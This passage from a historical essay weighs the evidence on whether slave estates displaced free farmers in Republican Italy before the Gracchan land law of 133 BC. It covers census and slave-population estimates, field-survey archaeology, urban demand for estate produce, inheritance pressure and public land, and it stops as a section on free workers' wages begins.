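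The blogger Dienekes (2009) objects that more hoards could mean that more people had money to bury, and that immigrants could have replaced the dead. Turchin himself did not regard the result as proof on its own, according to UConn Today's *Buried Coins May Help Solve Mystery of Ancient Roman Population* (2009). The prediction also conflicts with de Ligt and Hin, who both think the free population grew, so anyone who accepts the test in full must accept something like Brunt's decline. The result is some evidence against the high count, but probably not strong evidence.

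### Counting the slaves

No Roman census total for slaves exists. Brunt supposed that their number rose from 500,000 in 225 BC to 3 million under Augustus. Beloch and Hopkins preferred 2 million for the later date. Scheidel calls Brunt's 3 million "a pure guess" and thinks it more likely that the number rose from 200,000 in the late third century BC to about 1.2 million two hundred years later.

*Human Mobility in Roman Italy, II* (Scheidel 2005) estimates the number of slaves in Italy by adding together the likely demand for them in different parts of the economy, in towns and on farms. Scheidel concludes that the total did not exceed 1.5 million, because there was no obvious demand for 3 million.

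Cato's handbook allows a rough check of Brunt's estimate. Cato's vineyard and olive farm together had 29 workers on 85 hectares. If two million of the slaves in Brunt's estimate had worked on farms staffed like these, the farms would have covered about 59,000 square kilometres. Beloch estimated that mainland Italy had 100,000 square kilometres of cultivable land. Slave estates would therefore have taken up more than half of it, with several million free country people on the rest. Cato's two farms may not be typical, but estates with fewer workers per hectare would have needed more land for the same number of slaves.

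The number of slaves in Italy at one time is much smaller than the number who were brought there. Over any period,

*imports = growth in the slave population + deaths + slaves freed − births.*

Each term on the right is uncertain. Men probably outnumbered women among the slaves, and the greater the imbalance, the fewer children there were to replace the dead. High mortality raises the number of imports needed, and so does frequent manumission (the freeing of slaves), because owners may want to replace the slaves they free. If Roth is right that many women and families lived on the estates, births made up for more of the losses and fewer imports were needed.

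Scheidel calculates that a net increase of a million slaves over two centuries required 3 to 4 million imports, or 15,000 to 20,000 a year. Two to three million of those imports therefore offset an excess of deaths and manumissions over births. If the slave population rose steadily from 200,000 to 1.2 million, it averaged 700,000, and the excess was about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of that average each year. Applying the same rates to Brunt's figures would require 7.5 to 10 million imports. Small changes in the yearly rate greatly change the total over two hundred years, and Scheidel's earlier article gives a range of 2 to 4 million imports.

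The margin of error is therefore wide. Estimates of the slave population under Augustus range from about 1 million to Frank's 4 million, and those for the late third century from 200,000 to 500,000. Scheidel offers his figure of 1.2 million only as an order of magnitude. His upper limit is better supported than any exact figure below it because he based it on how many slaves the economy could employ rather than on a count of captives.

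### What the combinations mean for displacement

The table below combines the free and slave estimates in several ways. Populations are in millions, and the last column gives slaves as a share of the total population.

| Reading | Free, 225 BC | Free, 28 BC | Slaves under Augustus | Slave share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low count with Brunt's slaves | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 43% |
| Low count with Scheidel's slaves | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 23% |
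| Middle count | 4.95 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 18% |
| High count (Lo Cascio) | at least 6 | 11.5–12.25 | 1.5–2.5 | 12–17% |

Only Brunt's figures imply that slaves replaced free people across Italy as a whole, with 2.5 million more slaves and half a million fewer free people. His estimate of the number of slaves is also the least plausible.

With Scheidel's estimate instead, there are about a million more slaves, many of whom worked in towns. They could still have replaced some of the free people lost from the countryside. We cannot tell from the totals whether slaves pushed farmers out or took over land whose owners had died in the army, emigrated or moved to Rome. De Ligt's figures make the possible effect smaller still, because the free rural population falls from 3.5 to 3.1 million, or about 11 per cent, over roughly two centuries. A larger share of families may have lost their farms if others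 multiplied elsewhere.

On the middle count, free people and slaves both increased. Estates could have ruined farmers in some districts and crowded others onto worse land without free farmers declining as a class. Hin herself argues from archaeological surveys that the growth of villas did not undermine smallholders. The high count leaves the least room for displacement, because the free population would have roughly doubled and many families would have run short of land even without slavery.

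Freed slaves complicate all four readings. They and their children became citizens, so the number of citizens could have held steady or risen even as the number from old farming families fell. Each row also compares 225 BC with 28 BC, which makes it hard to use the figures to explain the events of 133 BC. A decline between those years could have come entirely during the civil wars of the first century, long after Tiberius Gracchus died.

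## Whether slave estates took the place of small farms

Population totals cannot show what happened on any particular farm, but two other kinds of evidence come closer. Archaeologists have searched the Italian countryside for farms, and economic historians have calculated how much land slave estates could have cultivated before they ran out of customers. Neither approach relies on Appian or Plutarch, so both avoid a problem with the usual case. In *The Development of Agriculture in the ‘Ager Cosanus’ during the Roman Republic*, Rathbone (1981) argues that this case is circular, because historians took both the political crisis and the ruin of the farmers from the same ancient writers, then used the ruin to explain the crisis.

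### From surface pottery to farms

In a field survey, archaeologists walk in lines across ploughed fields and collect the pottery, tile and building stone they find on the surface. They record a dense scatter as a site. They usually classify a small scatter as a farm, a larger one with signs of comfort, such as mosaic or marble, as a villa, and a very large one as a village. They date the site by its tableware. In Italy, glossy black tableware dates from roughly 350 to 30 BC, and the glossy red tableware that followed it dates from then until about AD 100.

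Archaeologists who survey fields on foot find only some of the places where people lived. Ancient writers mention peasants in huts of perishable material, and poor families owned little fine pottery. According to de Ligt and Northwood, Rathbone concluded in 2008 that surveys have missed the vast majority of these huts. Other families lived in villages, many of them probably on hilltops where few archaeologists have looked. Witcher's *Regional Field Survey and the Demography of Roman Italy* gives one estimate that archaeologists have located only 20 to 33 per cent of the sites around Cosa, a colony that Rome founded on the Etruscan coast in 273 BC. Such estimates compare the farms archaeologists have found with the number of settlers recorded in historical texts.

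Excavation can show what kind of site left a scatter of sherds, but archaeologists have dug very few small farms. In *The Roman Peasant Project, 2009-2014*, de Ligt (2022) reports that the project excavated eight non-elite sites in southern Tuscany, almost doubling the number of such sites excavated in Roman Italy.

### Cosa and the Tiber valley

Stephen Dyson surveyed the territory of Cosa between 1974 and 1976 and found 59 small sites from the Republic but only 37 from the early Empire, which at first sight supports the displacement thesis. Rathbone broke down these totals and found that 31 sites had only Republican pottery, 28 had pottery from both periods, and nine had only imperial pottery. More farms disappeared than the net fall suggests, but almost a quarter of the later ones were new, so people were still founding small farms in a district full of villas.

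Rathbone also doubts that people abandoned all 31 sites, and thinks the pottery is too weak as evidence to show that a site was deserted. Many small sites yielded fewer than ten datable sherds, in poor condition. If the red ware was more expensive than the black, or on sale for a shorter time, a family could have stayed on its farm without leaving any red ware for Dyson to find.

The handbooks' advice to hire free workers at harvest suggests that villas depended on families nearby, and Rathbone calculates how many extra workers they needed. From modern Italian records, he estimates that harvesting the grapes on 100 iugera took 625 to 800 days of labour, and that pressing and other tasks at least doubled the total. Thirteen slaves could supply at most 400 of those days, so the owner had to find at least 850 more within about a month, the work of nearly thirty extra people. Buying slaves for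 the harvest made little sense, because each cost around 2,000 sesterces and then about 300 a year to keep, and most would have had little to do for the other eleven months. Rathbone knows of no ancient reference to estates hiring harvesters from among the urban poor. Cato advised owners to stay on good terms with their neighbours, who would then be more willing to work for them.

A second survey shows how hard it is to date a decline. John Ward-Perkins began surveying South Etruria, north of Rome, in the mid-1950s, and his teams continued for 25 years. In the late 1990s the Tiber Valley Project restudied about 90,000 of the pieces of pottery they had collected and redated every site.

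| Period | Occupied sites | Black-gloss sherds datable to the period |
|---|---|---|
| 350–250 BC | 513 | 1,251 |
| 250–150 BC | 199 | 261 |
| 150–30 BC | 561 | 388, plus other datable wares |
| 30 BC–AD 100 | 1,486 | – |

The number of sites fell by more than half and then recovered. Even at face value, this does not fit the displacement thesis, because the fall began long before slave estates could have caused it and the recovery came when they were supposed to be spreading. Witcher doubts that the fall happened at all. Only 4 per cent of the black-gloss sherds definitely date to 250–150 BC, so archaeologists would need about 25 sherds from a site to expect one from that century. Ward-Perkins's teams collected six on average. More than a third of the sites that seem empty in that century had occupants again in the next, as one would expect if the people had never left and only their pottery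 was scarce. The supposedly empty sites are also scattered at random among the others, with no cluster around villas. He thinks the sherds are not enough evidence to tell whether the population fell or held steady.

### Twenty-seven surveys compared

A single district proves little about Italy, so Launaro, in *Peasants and Slaves* (2011), combined 27 surveys covering about 5,000 sites. Archaeologists had classified the sites in different ways, so he reclassified them all as small farms, larger farms, villages or villas. He then compared two periods of 150 years, from 200 to 50 BC and from 50 BC to AD 100, and adjusted the counts because the black pottery was in use for much longer than the red pottery.

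Villas increased in most of Italy, and so did farms and villages, which archaeologists traditionally associate with free people. The main exceptions were central and coastal Etruria and the south-east. If slave estates had generally replaced small farms, villas should have increased at the expense of farms and villages, but in most surveys they did not.

Totals for a whole survey could still hide displacement if villas took over the good land in the middle of a district while a growing number of free families crowded onto its poor edges. Launaro tested for this in the 19 surveys with good enough maps. He drew a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres around each villa, an area of about 1,250 iugera, which is two and a half times the limit in Tiberius Gracchus's land law. He compared the trends inside and outside the circles. He counted a change of less than 10 per cent as stability, and also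 treated the free rural population as stable if farms declined while villages grew, or the reverse.

Launaro counts 33 of 38 zones where the free population did not decline. His list of individual surveys gives a slightly different total because two surveys lay entirely within a kilometre of villas, and so had no outer zone, and three others showed a decline in both zones.

| Trend in free rural population | Within 1,000 m of a villa | Farther away |
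|---|---|---|
| Growth | 11 surveys | 9 surveys |
| Stability | 5 | 5 |
| Decline | 3 | 3 |

In total, 30 of the 36 zones (83 per cent) show no decline. More important, the two columns are almost the same. Free people were no more likely to disappear near a villa than far from one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that villas were the main cause.

The three declines are in the province of Siena, in the Albegna valley near Cosa and around Venusia in the south. In the Albegna valley, the number of farms fell by 20 per cent near villas and by only 2 per cent elsewhere, much as the displacement thesis predicts. Around Siena, the number of farms fell at about the same rate near villas as elsewhere, and the number of villages near villas fell by 53 per cent. Because there were very few villas around Siena, Launaro attributes the decline there to Sulla's confiscations and to a new colony,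 Saena Iulia, that drew people into town. Two of the three areas are in Etruria, where Tiberius Gracchus reportedly saw slaves at work and few free people.

Launaro's rule for combining farms and villages favours his own view. In the Biferno valley, on the Adriatic side, farms declined by as much as 31 per cent while villages grew by as much as 150 per cent, so the valley counts as stable. Launaro thinks people moved from scattered houses into villages. But a family that lost its land and moved to a village to work for wages would produce the same pattern, so his test can detect people leaving a district but not those who lost their farms and stayed.

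### Growth, or easier pottery to find?

Saskia Hin noticed that the surveys with the fewest late Republican farms show the largest growth afterwards. She argued that a survey is reliable only if it covers enough ground to include different kinds of terrain. Only six of the 27 surveys meet that standard, and they show much weaker growth. Launaro replies that thinly settled districts had the most room for newcomers. He also quotes Walter Scheidel, who mostly agreed with Hin but objected that errors in small samples should go in both directions, and these all go up.

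If Republican pottery is harder to find than imperial pottery, field walkers will miss more of the earlier farms everywhere, and the surveys that miss the most will have both the lowest starting counts and the steepest apparent growth. Luuk de Ligt (2012) raises a version of this problem in *Alessandro Launaro*, his review of Launaro's book. He suggests that as towns grew and trade spread, more country people may have bought fine tableware, which would make their farms visible to archaeologists without any rise in population. Work by Tymon de Haas makes this more plausible. He found that even remote rural communities became part of economic networks beyond their own region, according to Marzano (2018) in *Marzano on De Hass and Tol, The Economic Integration of Roman Italy*. Launaro's adjustment for the length of the periods cannot account for farms whose occupants left no datable pottery.

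De Ligt also objects that some of the surveys found few sites and that site categories still differ between surveys. Two surveys in Liguria found fewer than ten late Republican sites each, and one in the south found nine farms and two villages. In one survey any site over 500 square metres is a villa, while in another a site of 400 to 800 square metres is a medium-sized farm.

Robin Osborne has pointed to a similar problem with estimating population from sites. As Witcher explains, archaeologists usually assign about five people to a farm but calculate a village's population from its area. A scatter of one hectare may therefore be counted as five people in one survey and a hundred in another. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses surveys to calculate the population of Italy. It matters less for Launaro, who compares trends and only needs each survey to use the same rule for both periods.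 Still, he has to assume that the average farm held about as many people in AD 50 as in 150 BC.

Despite his criticisms, de Ligt accepts that the number of farms increased in most surveys and that the rural population probably grew. He agrees that this undermines the old view that slavery sent free country people into irreversible decline. His agreement carries some weight because he favours the low count, while Launaro used the surveys to argue for the high one.

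Launaro and de Ligt disagree about when the growth occurred. Launaro's second period ends 130 years after the civil wars, so the increase could have happened almost entirely during the peace under the emperors. In the Tiber valley, more than 60 per cent of sites first appear in the first century AD. Launaro thinks the growth must have started earlier. He says that on the traditional account the countryside had still not recovered by AD 47, so all the growth would have to fit into the next fifty years or so, which included a civil war and the eruption of Vesuvius. De Ligt does not accept that the low count requires such a long decline, and he sees no reason why growth could not have resumed in the late 20s BC.

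De Ligt's timetable seems at least as likely as Launaro's. If it is right, the surveys rule out a permanent replacement of free farmers across most of Italy but not a temporary crisis around 133 BC. Launaro says that his figures are averages over 150 years and could hide large short-term changes. A generation of evictions followed by recovery would barely show in them, but it would be long enough to cause a political crisis.

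The dates of the villas are more helpful on this point. De Ligt and Northwood write that surveys outside South Etruria seem to show hardly any large wine and oil villas before the early decades of the first century BC. Settefinestre, a large villa near Cosa, dates from about 70 to 60 BC, although it may have replaced an older one in the valley below. There were earlier villas at Centocelle, just east of Rome, where owners rebuilt their farmhouses on a much grander scale at the end of the second century BC. The vineyard at one of them grew from 1.6 to 8.8 iugera, but Witcher (2016) reports in *Agricultural production in Roman Italy* that the estates there probably stayed about the same size, at 50 to 70 iugera. These villas grew out of ordinary farms on the same land, so their owners need not have displaced anyone.

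### A farm can survive when its owner does not

Pottery does not show who owned the land. A tenant's farm looks like an owner's farm, and a slave family could have lived in either. Some of the small farms on Launaro's maps may therefore have belonged to the rich.

Witcher and Helen Goodchild modelled crop yields around Veii, a short distance north of Rome. They found that new small farms of the early Empire stood on potentially more productive land than older farms or new villas did, though they had expected to find small farms on the worst land. Ordinary families could hardly have outbid senators for the best fields near Rome, so Witcher thinks the likeliest explanation is that large landowners there divided their estates and let them to tenants.

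Launaro agrees that many smallholders who lost their land could have remained on it as tenants. This differs from the process Appian describes, because no slave replaces the farmer, but it might have had some of the same political effects. A smallholder who became a tenant could fall below the property requirement for army service while still ploughing the same field and leaving behind the same kind of pottery.

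### How much land the towns could use

Most of the estates' customers lived in towns, so urban demand limited how much land the estates could use. Willem Jongman first made this argument in 2003, and Nathan Rosenstein developed it a few years later. Launaro then chose every assumption to favour slavery, to see how large the estates could have been in the first century BC.

Launaro started with the highest available estimate of the free urban population, 2.7 million, and added 800,000 free people in Rome and 100,000 soldiers. He assumed that each of them consumed 160 litres of wine and 30 litres of oil a year. He assumed that the 2.7 million also ate 266 kilograms of Italian wheat each, since Rome's free population and the army got most of their grain from overseas. He then added a million urban slaves, who consumed somewhat less per head. For exports, he extrapolated from 167 known shipwrecks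 with Italian wine jars to about 75 million litres a year. This estimate is very rough, but even ten times as much wine would add only about 3,400 square kilometres of vines.

He then divided demand by the usual estimates of yield. The last column shows the number of slaves for each crop, calculated from Cato's and Columella's staffing figures.

| Crop | Yearly demand | Yield per hectare | Land needed | Slaves per hectare | Slaves needed |
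|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 751 million litres | 2,000 litres | 3,756 km² | 0.57 | 214,000 |
| Oil | 128 million litres | 440 litres | 2,909 km² | 0.217 | 63,000 |
| Wheat | 918 million kg | 400 kg | 22,955 km² | 0.16 | 367,000 |

Farmers can sow wheat between olive trees, so the olives need no extra land. Launaro adds 100,000 slaves for supporting work and some more to grow the slaves' own food, which brings his total to 850,000 rural slaves on 31,386 square kilometres. (His separate figures for land add up to 31,772, about 1 per cent more.) The 31,386 square kilometres are 31 per cent of Italy's farmland on Brunt's estimate, 25 per cent on Witcher's and 23 per cent on Lo Cascio's. The 23 per cent figure is the most consistent, because only the high count allows for so many townspeople, and Lo Cascio's estimate of farmland goes with that count.

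Asked whether he believes the figures, Launaro answers "Not in the slightest". They are based on the assumptions that slaves grew everything the towns bought and that smallholders never sold grain at market. Most of the land in the figures is for wheat, the crop that small farmers were most likely to sell. Wine and oil, the main products of the estates in Cato's handbook, need less than 7,000 square kilometres and fewer than 300,000 slaves.

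The limit was probably lower still in Tiberius Gracchus's day, when the towns were smaller. But it still allows for a great deal of displacement. If slave estates had taken a quarter of Italy's farmland from smallholders, that would have been enough to prompt an account like Appian's. The calculation shows that slave estates could not have replaced free farmers throughout Italy, but only the surveys suggest that the real figure was much lower than a quarter.

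### Did the estates make their owners rich?

Rosenstein (2008), in *Aristocrats and Agriculture in the Middle and Late Republic*, used the size of the market to argue that farming could not have paid for most senators' way of life. He divided urban demand among the senators, other wealthy citizens and town councillors who owned land, assigning none to peasants. Around 200 BC, the average landowner's share of the wine and oil market could have come from 26 iugera. By 50 BC it needed 54, only about half the size of Cato's vineyard.

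The wine in that later share came to about 560 amphorae, jars of about 26 litres each. At Rosenstein's prices of 8.5 to 15 sesterces a jar, it brought in 4,769 to 8,416 sesterces a year before costs. A legionary earned 900 sesterces a year after Caesar doubled the pay, so this was a comfortable income but well short of a senator's fortune. Rosenstein concludes that the rich made their money from lending and other business, and bought land largely for prestige.

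Launaro objects that these prices are too low. Known prices for a jar of wine are 12 to 48 sesterces at Pompeii, 24 to 54 at Herculaneum and 61 to 88 in Rome. At the Roman prices, the same 560 jars would have sold for 34,000 to 49,000 sesterces. Rosenstein assumes that landowners sold their crops at the farm or to middlemen, but a rich man could store his wine until prices rose and have his own agents sell it in the city.

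Rosenstein's prices may well be too low, but Launaro's comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because shop prices also had to cover transport and the shop's own costs. Pompeii and Herculaneum were inhabited until AD 79, so many of the prices there may date from a century or more after the estates in question. An average share is also a poor guide to the largest landowners, who could have made fortunes while many others made almost nothing. Launaro leaves the question of profits open, since higher prices would have made the owners richer without increasing how much the townspeople drank.

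The dispute still matters to the displacement thesis because it concerns landowners' motives. If estates made little money, few landowners had a strong commercial reason to evict their neighbours and buy slaves. But a senator who wanted land for prestige could keep buying it after urban demand for his wine and other produce was met, and then let it to tenants or graze animals on it. The calculation leaves out livestock, although the slaves in Gaius Gracchus's pamphlet included herdsmen.

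A limit on slave estates across Italy as a whole does not rule out that they displaced farmers on the most valuable land. Villas and the remains of wine and oil production cluster around Rome, along the west coast of central Italy and in former colonies, where growers could reach their buyers cheaply. Families there might have faced intense pressure to sell even if those in the hills faced none.

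Launaro looked for such pressure by drawing circles of five kilometres around towns in the 12 surveys that allowed it. The free rural population inside the circles declined in only two surveys, those of the Biferno valley and the country around Venusia. In seven of the 12, villas multiplied faster far from town than close to it. Launaro's explanation is that rich buyers had taken the best sites near the towns relatively early, so later buyers had to go farther out. If so, the evictions on the best land may have happened early in his first period, and comparing that period with the next would not reveal them. He thinks the population near towns in the Biferno valley declined probably because people had moved into towns and villages. He does not extend that explanation to Venusia, where eviction remains possible.

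## Other reasons why land ran short: war, inheritance and public land

If slave estates displaced farmers only in some districts, something else must have added to the demand for land in 133 BC. Families can run out of land without being evicted. A farm that feeds one household will not feed the households of three grown sons, and once the state stops handing out new land, two of them have to go elsewhere. Historians who doubt the displacement thesis base their alternative explanation on this problem. They begin with the army because the older account blamed conscription for ruining the farms.

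### How a farm could spare its sons

Rosenstein (2005), in *Rome at War*, worked out how much labour a farming family needed at each stage of its life. A newly married couple with small children had several people to feed and only two adults to work, so losing the father would have been a disaster. Fifteen or twenty years later, the father and perhaps two grown sons could do far more work than the same plot required. Then the parents aged, a son married and took over, and the family was short of workers again.

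Rome called men up from the age of 17, and Rosenstein puts the end of their main years of service at about 28. He also thinks that men married in their late twenties. If so, the typical conscript was a bachelor who left home when his family could most easily spare him and came back in time to marry. Rosenstein concludes that families often had enough surplus labour to meet the demands of conscription.

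A wheat farm of ten iugera needed less than half of one person's working year, at the 0.16 workers per hectare that Launaro used for slave estates. This estimate is rough, because it assumes a team of oxen, which a poor family might not have had, and because harvest work came all at once. Even so, a farm that size could hardly have kept three men busy. De Ligt and Northwood add that many households probably included other relatives, and that military service could bring in more money than an idle son earned at home.

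The argument depends heavily on the age of marriage. If many men married at 20, the army was taking husbands and fathers. The argument also describes typical families, so a widow whose only son was in Spain could still have lost her farm. But if conscription had ruined farmers in general, the damage should have been worst well before Tiberius Gracchus's time. Devereaux points out that Rome's armies in the 150s, 140s and 130s BC were substantially smaller than those of 218 to 168.

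### When fewer soldiers died

War also reduced the demand for land by killing people who would have needed it. In a chapter of the 2008 collection, Rosenstein argues that a surprisingly high proportion of the men sent to war early in the second century never returned. No record of the total survives, but small differences in the yearly death rate would have added up. If 5 per cent of soldiers died each year, from disease as well as in battle, about 30 of every 100 recruits would be dead after seven years. At 1 per cent, about seven would be.

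When a soldier died, there was one fewer brother to claim a share of the family farm. Rosenstein thinks the survivors, who could get land more easily, had less reason to put off marriage or limit births, and so had more children. Heavy losses and large families could balance each other for generations.

The balance ended when the losses fell. From the late 170s BC, for about sixteen years, Rome called up far fewer men than before, and those who served saw little combat. More of them lived to marry, and Rosenstein assumes that they did not have smaller families to compensate. He therefore expects an unusually large generation of sons, some of whom were in their mid- to late twenties by 133 BC and needed land before they could marry.

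That timing is tight, because a man who turned 17 in 172 BC and married at 28 would have had his first son around 160, and the son would have been about 27 in 133. Men who came of age a few years later had sons who were still teenagers or small boys when Tiberius took office. The large generation would therefore have been looking for farms mainly in the 120s. Much of the pressure in 133 must have come from older men who had survived the quiet years and never found a farm of their own.

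Rosenstein suggests that disease killed fewer people too. Ancient authors report several outbreaks between 187 and 174 BC, but only two more before the end of the century, in 165 and 142. He admits that this is an argument from silence, and it is a weak one, because Livy's full text breaks off in 167 BC and the later writers who drew on him recorded much less.

### More heirs and no new colonies

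According to García Mac Gaw, De Ligt calculates that the census tallies between 203 and 163 BC imply growth of about 1.1 per cent a year, or 55 per cent over forty years, as Italy recovered from Hannibal's war. Few pre-modern populations grew so fast for so long, and some of the rise may come from officials registering people they had missed in wartime. De Ligt's case for long-term growth needs only a much slower rate.

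While Rome was founding colonies in Italy, it could send surplus sons to farm confiscated land. This ended after the 170s BC because, as Devereaux explains, Rome already controlled all of Italy and was not yet settling colonists overseas. If a family with ten iugera had two surviving sons, they could then take five iugera each, and perhaps both fall below the property requirement for the army, or one could keep the farm while the other looked for paid work, probably in Rome.

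Even slow population growth can make many people landless. Suppose 100 families live on 100 farms that are too small to divide. If the number of families rises by 10 per cent, ten of them have no farm. After another 10 per cent rise there are 121 families and 21 have no farm, so the number of landless families has more than doubled while the population grew by only a tenth. Rosenstein takes this effect from Jack Goldstone's work on the English and French revolutions.

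An owner who stocked his estate with slaves could therefore have worsened the land shortage without evicting anyone, because his land was no longer available to other people's younger sons. Surveys that count surviving farms would miss this effect, since they cannot count farms that people were never able to start.

The growth account still needs an explanation for the falling census tally. Devereaux, following a theory John Rich put forward in 1983, thinks farmers hid property to avoid fighting in the war against Numantia, a hill town in Spain with little worth looting. Simon Northwood objects that citizens declared their property in public, so he thinks only the truly landless could disappear from the tally. If he is right, de Ligt has the better explanation, that many of the missing recruits had really become too poor to serve.

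Two other historians reject more of this account. Geoffrey Kron argues that small farmers who kept animals had plenty of manure and got excellent yields, and he doubts that there was an agrarian crisis. Adamo (2016), in *Sedes et rura*, argues that peasants owned little or no land at any time in the Republic, and that those who received plots from the state were too poor to keep them. He adds that Roman writers had been idealising a lost nation of farmers since Fabius Pictor, the earliest Roman historian. In his view, the discontent of 133 BC may have come from growing inequality rather than outright ruin.

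If Adamo is right, displacement by slaves and divided inheritances both matter less, because families could not lose or split farms they had never owned. His view is hard to reconcile with the army's recruitment of men of property for generations, unless the property requirement was very low. But it is a good reason not to assume that every poor man in 133 BC came from a family that had once been secure.

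### Who held the public land

Tiberius Gracchus proposed to give the landless farms on public land. In another chapter of the 2008 collection, Saskia Roselaar shows that this term covered several kinds of land. The state had sold some of it and leased some out. In 200 BC it also handed over some of the land within fifty miles of Rome, on terms that gave the holders secure possession. Rome had confiscated the rest but never surveyed it, and any citizen could occupy it. Roselaar doubts that anyone collected the share of the harvest that Appian mentions, since the state kept no record of who was farming what. In her view, Tiberius's law applied only to this unsurveyed land.

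Very little public land was left near Rome. By the early second century most of the land in Latium, Campania, southern Etruria and the southern Sabine country had passed into private hands through colonies, grants to individual settlers, and the extension of citizenship to towns that kept their territory. The large tracts that remained were in southern Italy, where Rome had confiscated land from communities that defected to Hannibal, and in Picenum and the Po valley. Roselaar thinks most of the occupiers there were probably local Italians who had kept farming the land after Rome took it.

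Her map casts doubt on Appian's account, in which the rich build their estates out of public land. The best place for a commercial estate was near Rome, the biggest market in Italy, but there was hardly any public land there. Cato never mentions public land in his advice on buying a farm, and Plutarch does not say that the slaves Tiberius saw on his journey through Etruria were working on it.

Roselaar concludes that poor farmers around Rome lost private land, often by selling plots that had become too small to live on after repeated division among heirs. Rich neighbours who wanted to supply the city were ready to buy. She thinks that Tiberius and Gaius spoke of public land because the state could not redistribute any other kind, and that Appian and Plutarch took their emphasis from them. Her account keeps a limited form of the displacement thesis, in which slave estates did displace small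 farms, but mainly in central Italy and by purchase.

### The law of 133 BC

Tiberius's law revived an old limit of 500 iugera, and historians disagree about what it originally covered. Rich argues that the original law, of about 367 BC, applied to all the land a man held, both private and public, and punished offenders with a fine. The last known prosecutions date from 298 BC, and as wealthy Romans grew richer, many of them must have exceeded the limit. On Rich's reading, Tiberius made a large concession when he applied the limit only to public land.

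The main terms were these:

- Nobody could hold more than 500 iugera of public land. Appian adds an allowance for children, while the tradition that goes back to Livy gives a limit of 1,000 iugera.
- Holders would have secure possession of whatever they kept, and would pay no fine for having held too much. Tiberius first offered compensation for the land they gave up, but according to Plutarch he withdrew the offer when they opposed him.
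- A commission of three would recover the excess and give it to poor citizens in small plots, free of charge.
- The new owners could not sell their plots.

William Broadhead suggests that the ban on sales served to keep citizens where the state had settled them, as well as to stop the rich from buying the plots back. The first commissioners were Tiberius, his father-in-law and his brother Gaius, so opponents doubted that they would be impartial. Tiberius paid for the work with the revenues of Pergamum, a kingdom in Asia Minor whose last king had just left it to Rome.

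According to Appian, families occupying public land had borrowed against it, put dowries into it and divided it among their heirs. When the state reclaimed a field, it could therefore hurt a creditor or a son-in-law who had never farmed it.

Italian allies were in a worse position. Devereaux notes that the commission could take public land from them but could not give them any, although Rome had previously let allies join its colonies. He adds that many small farmers in allied communities were probably tenants or sharecroppers, who might lose their livelihood when a rich neighbour lost some of his land.

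The Senate let the commission continue after Tiberius's death, but lawsuits soon multiplied. As Devereaux recounts from Appian, nobody had properly surveyed the land, owners often could not prove which fields were theirs, and some people ended up with swamps. Scipio Aemilianus, the general who had destroyed Carthage, had the disputes transferred from the commissioners to a consul, who left for a war in Illyria without deciding any of them.

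### How many farmers did the commission settle?

The commissioners marked out land with inscribed stones, and some survive. Three come from Campania, which suggests that the commissioners found some public land even there, on the edges of the region. The stones are good evidence that the commission was at work, but they do not prove that poor citizens received farms, since the commission may have measured some land without distributing it.

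An inscription at Polla, in the southern region of Lucania, records a magistrate's boast that he was the first to make herdsmen give way to ploughmen on public land. His name is missing, but many scholars have identified him as one of the Gracchi's enemies. It would be odd for an enemy to take credit for such a policy. The archaeological evidence from the same district, the Vallo di Diano, is clearer. It suggests that the farms of Gracchan settlers were still flourishing under the early emperors, so some of the beneficiaries, or their successors, evidently did well.

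Much public land was still undivided in 91 BC because the commission had not reached it in the forty years since 133. Etruscans and Umbrians were still farming some of it, a number of them in secret, so they protested that year against a new plan to distribute land.

The census may give some measure of the law's success. The count rose from about 319,000 men in 131/0 BC to 394,736 in 125/4. That is an increase of roughly 76,000, or about 3.6 per cent a year, much too fast for births to explain. The simplest explanation is that the commission gave land to poor men, whom the censors had tended to overlook, and that the censors counted them once they were landowners, but the commission can hardly have handed out enough land to account for the whole increase. Giving 76,000 men ten iugera each would have taken 760,000 iugera, fifteen times the 50,000 that the state bought back in Campania in 165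 BC, and the commission lost its power to settle disputes within a few years.

Some historians think instead that the state lowered the army's property requirement, perhaps around 130 BC, and that censors therefore took more trouble to register poor citizens. Elio Lo Cascio disputes both the change and its effect on the census. The prospect of free land may also have encouraged poor men to register. These explanations are compatible, and no surviving text shows how much each contributed.

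All these explanations imply that most of the extra men were already alive in 131/0 BC. Roselaar therefore finds it very difficult to believe that the citizen population had been falling, although the count had dropped by 20,000 over almost thirty years from its peak of roughly 340,000 in 164/3 BC. If the censors counted equally well in 164/3 and 125/4, which nobody can confirm, the number of citizens grew by about 0.4 per cent a year between those dates. Still, the count of 125/4 fits de Ligt's view that the population grew moderately far better than Plutarch's account of an Italy emptied of free men.

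### Telling the explanations apart

Slave estates, population growth and weak titles to public land could each have caused a fight over land, but each should have left different evidence.

| | Slave estates replaced farmers | Free families outgrew the land | Occupiers had weak titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small farms before 133 BC | Fewer, especially near villas | More of them, or smaller ones | No particular change |
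| People without land | Evicted families | Younger sons, heirs to tiny shares | Anyone the state or a stronger neighbour removes |
| Worst-affected places | Where villas spread | Where people were most crowded | Where unsurveyed public land survived |
| Effect of handing out plots | Lasting relief if owners cannot sell | Relief until the next generation | New disputes over ownership |

The strongest evidence against slave displacement as a general cause is the dating of the villas, because few large ones outside the area around Rome are early enough. The census of 125/4 BC is evidence against any account that depends on a shrinking free population. Population growth explains both findings, although the surveys cannot confirm that it had begun by 133 BC, because the periods they use to date sites are too long.

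Appian writes that when Tiberius was campaigning for a second term, he called on his supporters in the countryside to come and vote, but they were busy with the harvest, so he turned to the people of the city. Many of those who wanted his law were evidently still living and working on the land. Paul Erdkamp, in the same 2008 collection, argues that Rome also drew many seasonal migrants looking for temporary jobs. Some of the poor men Tiberius saw in its streets may therefore have had a family farm to go back to, though perhaps not one they would inherit.

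Weak titles explain why the law met such fierce resistance, why the commission spent its time on lawsuits, and why the allies complained so soon, but not why so many citizens wanted plots. Much of the disputed land lay in the south, where people could quarrel over possession even if slaves had replaced nobody.

Around Rome, we cannot separate the effects of population growth from those of displacement by slave estates using the evidence we have, because the same family could be affected by both. For example, three brothers might inherit a farm too small to support them all and sell it to a neighbour who worked it with slaves.

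## What unfree or artificial labour does to free workers' pay

The brothers who sold their farm would have to work for somebody else. Their neighbour's slaves did much of the work he might otherwise have paid the brothers to do, but he also needed outside pickers for his vines every autumn. Very few wage figures survive from Republican Italy to show which effect was larger, so historians have had to argue from bones, from economic theory and from the better evidence of other times and places.

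### A model with a fixed amount of land

Economists often describe a farming economy with one equation:

*Y = A·T^(1−a)·N^a*

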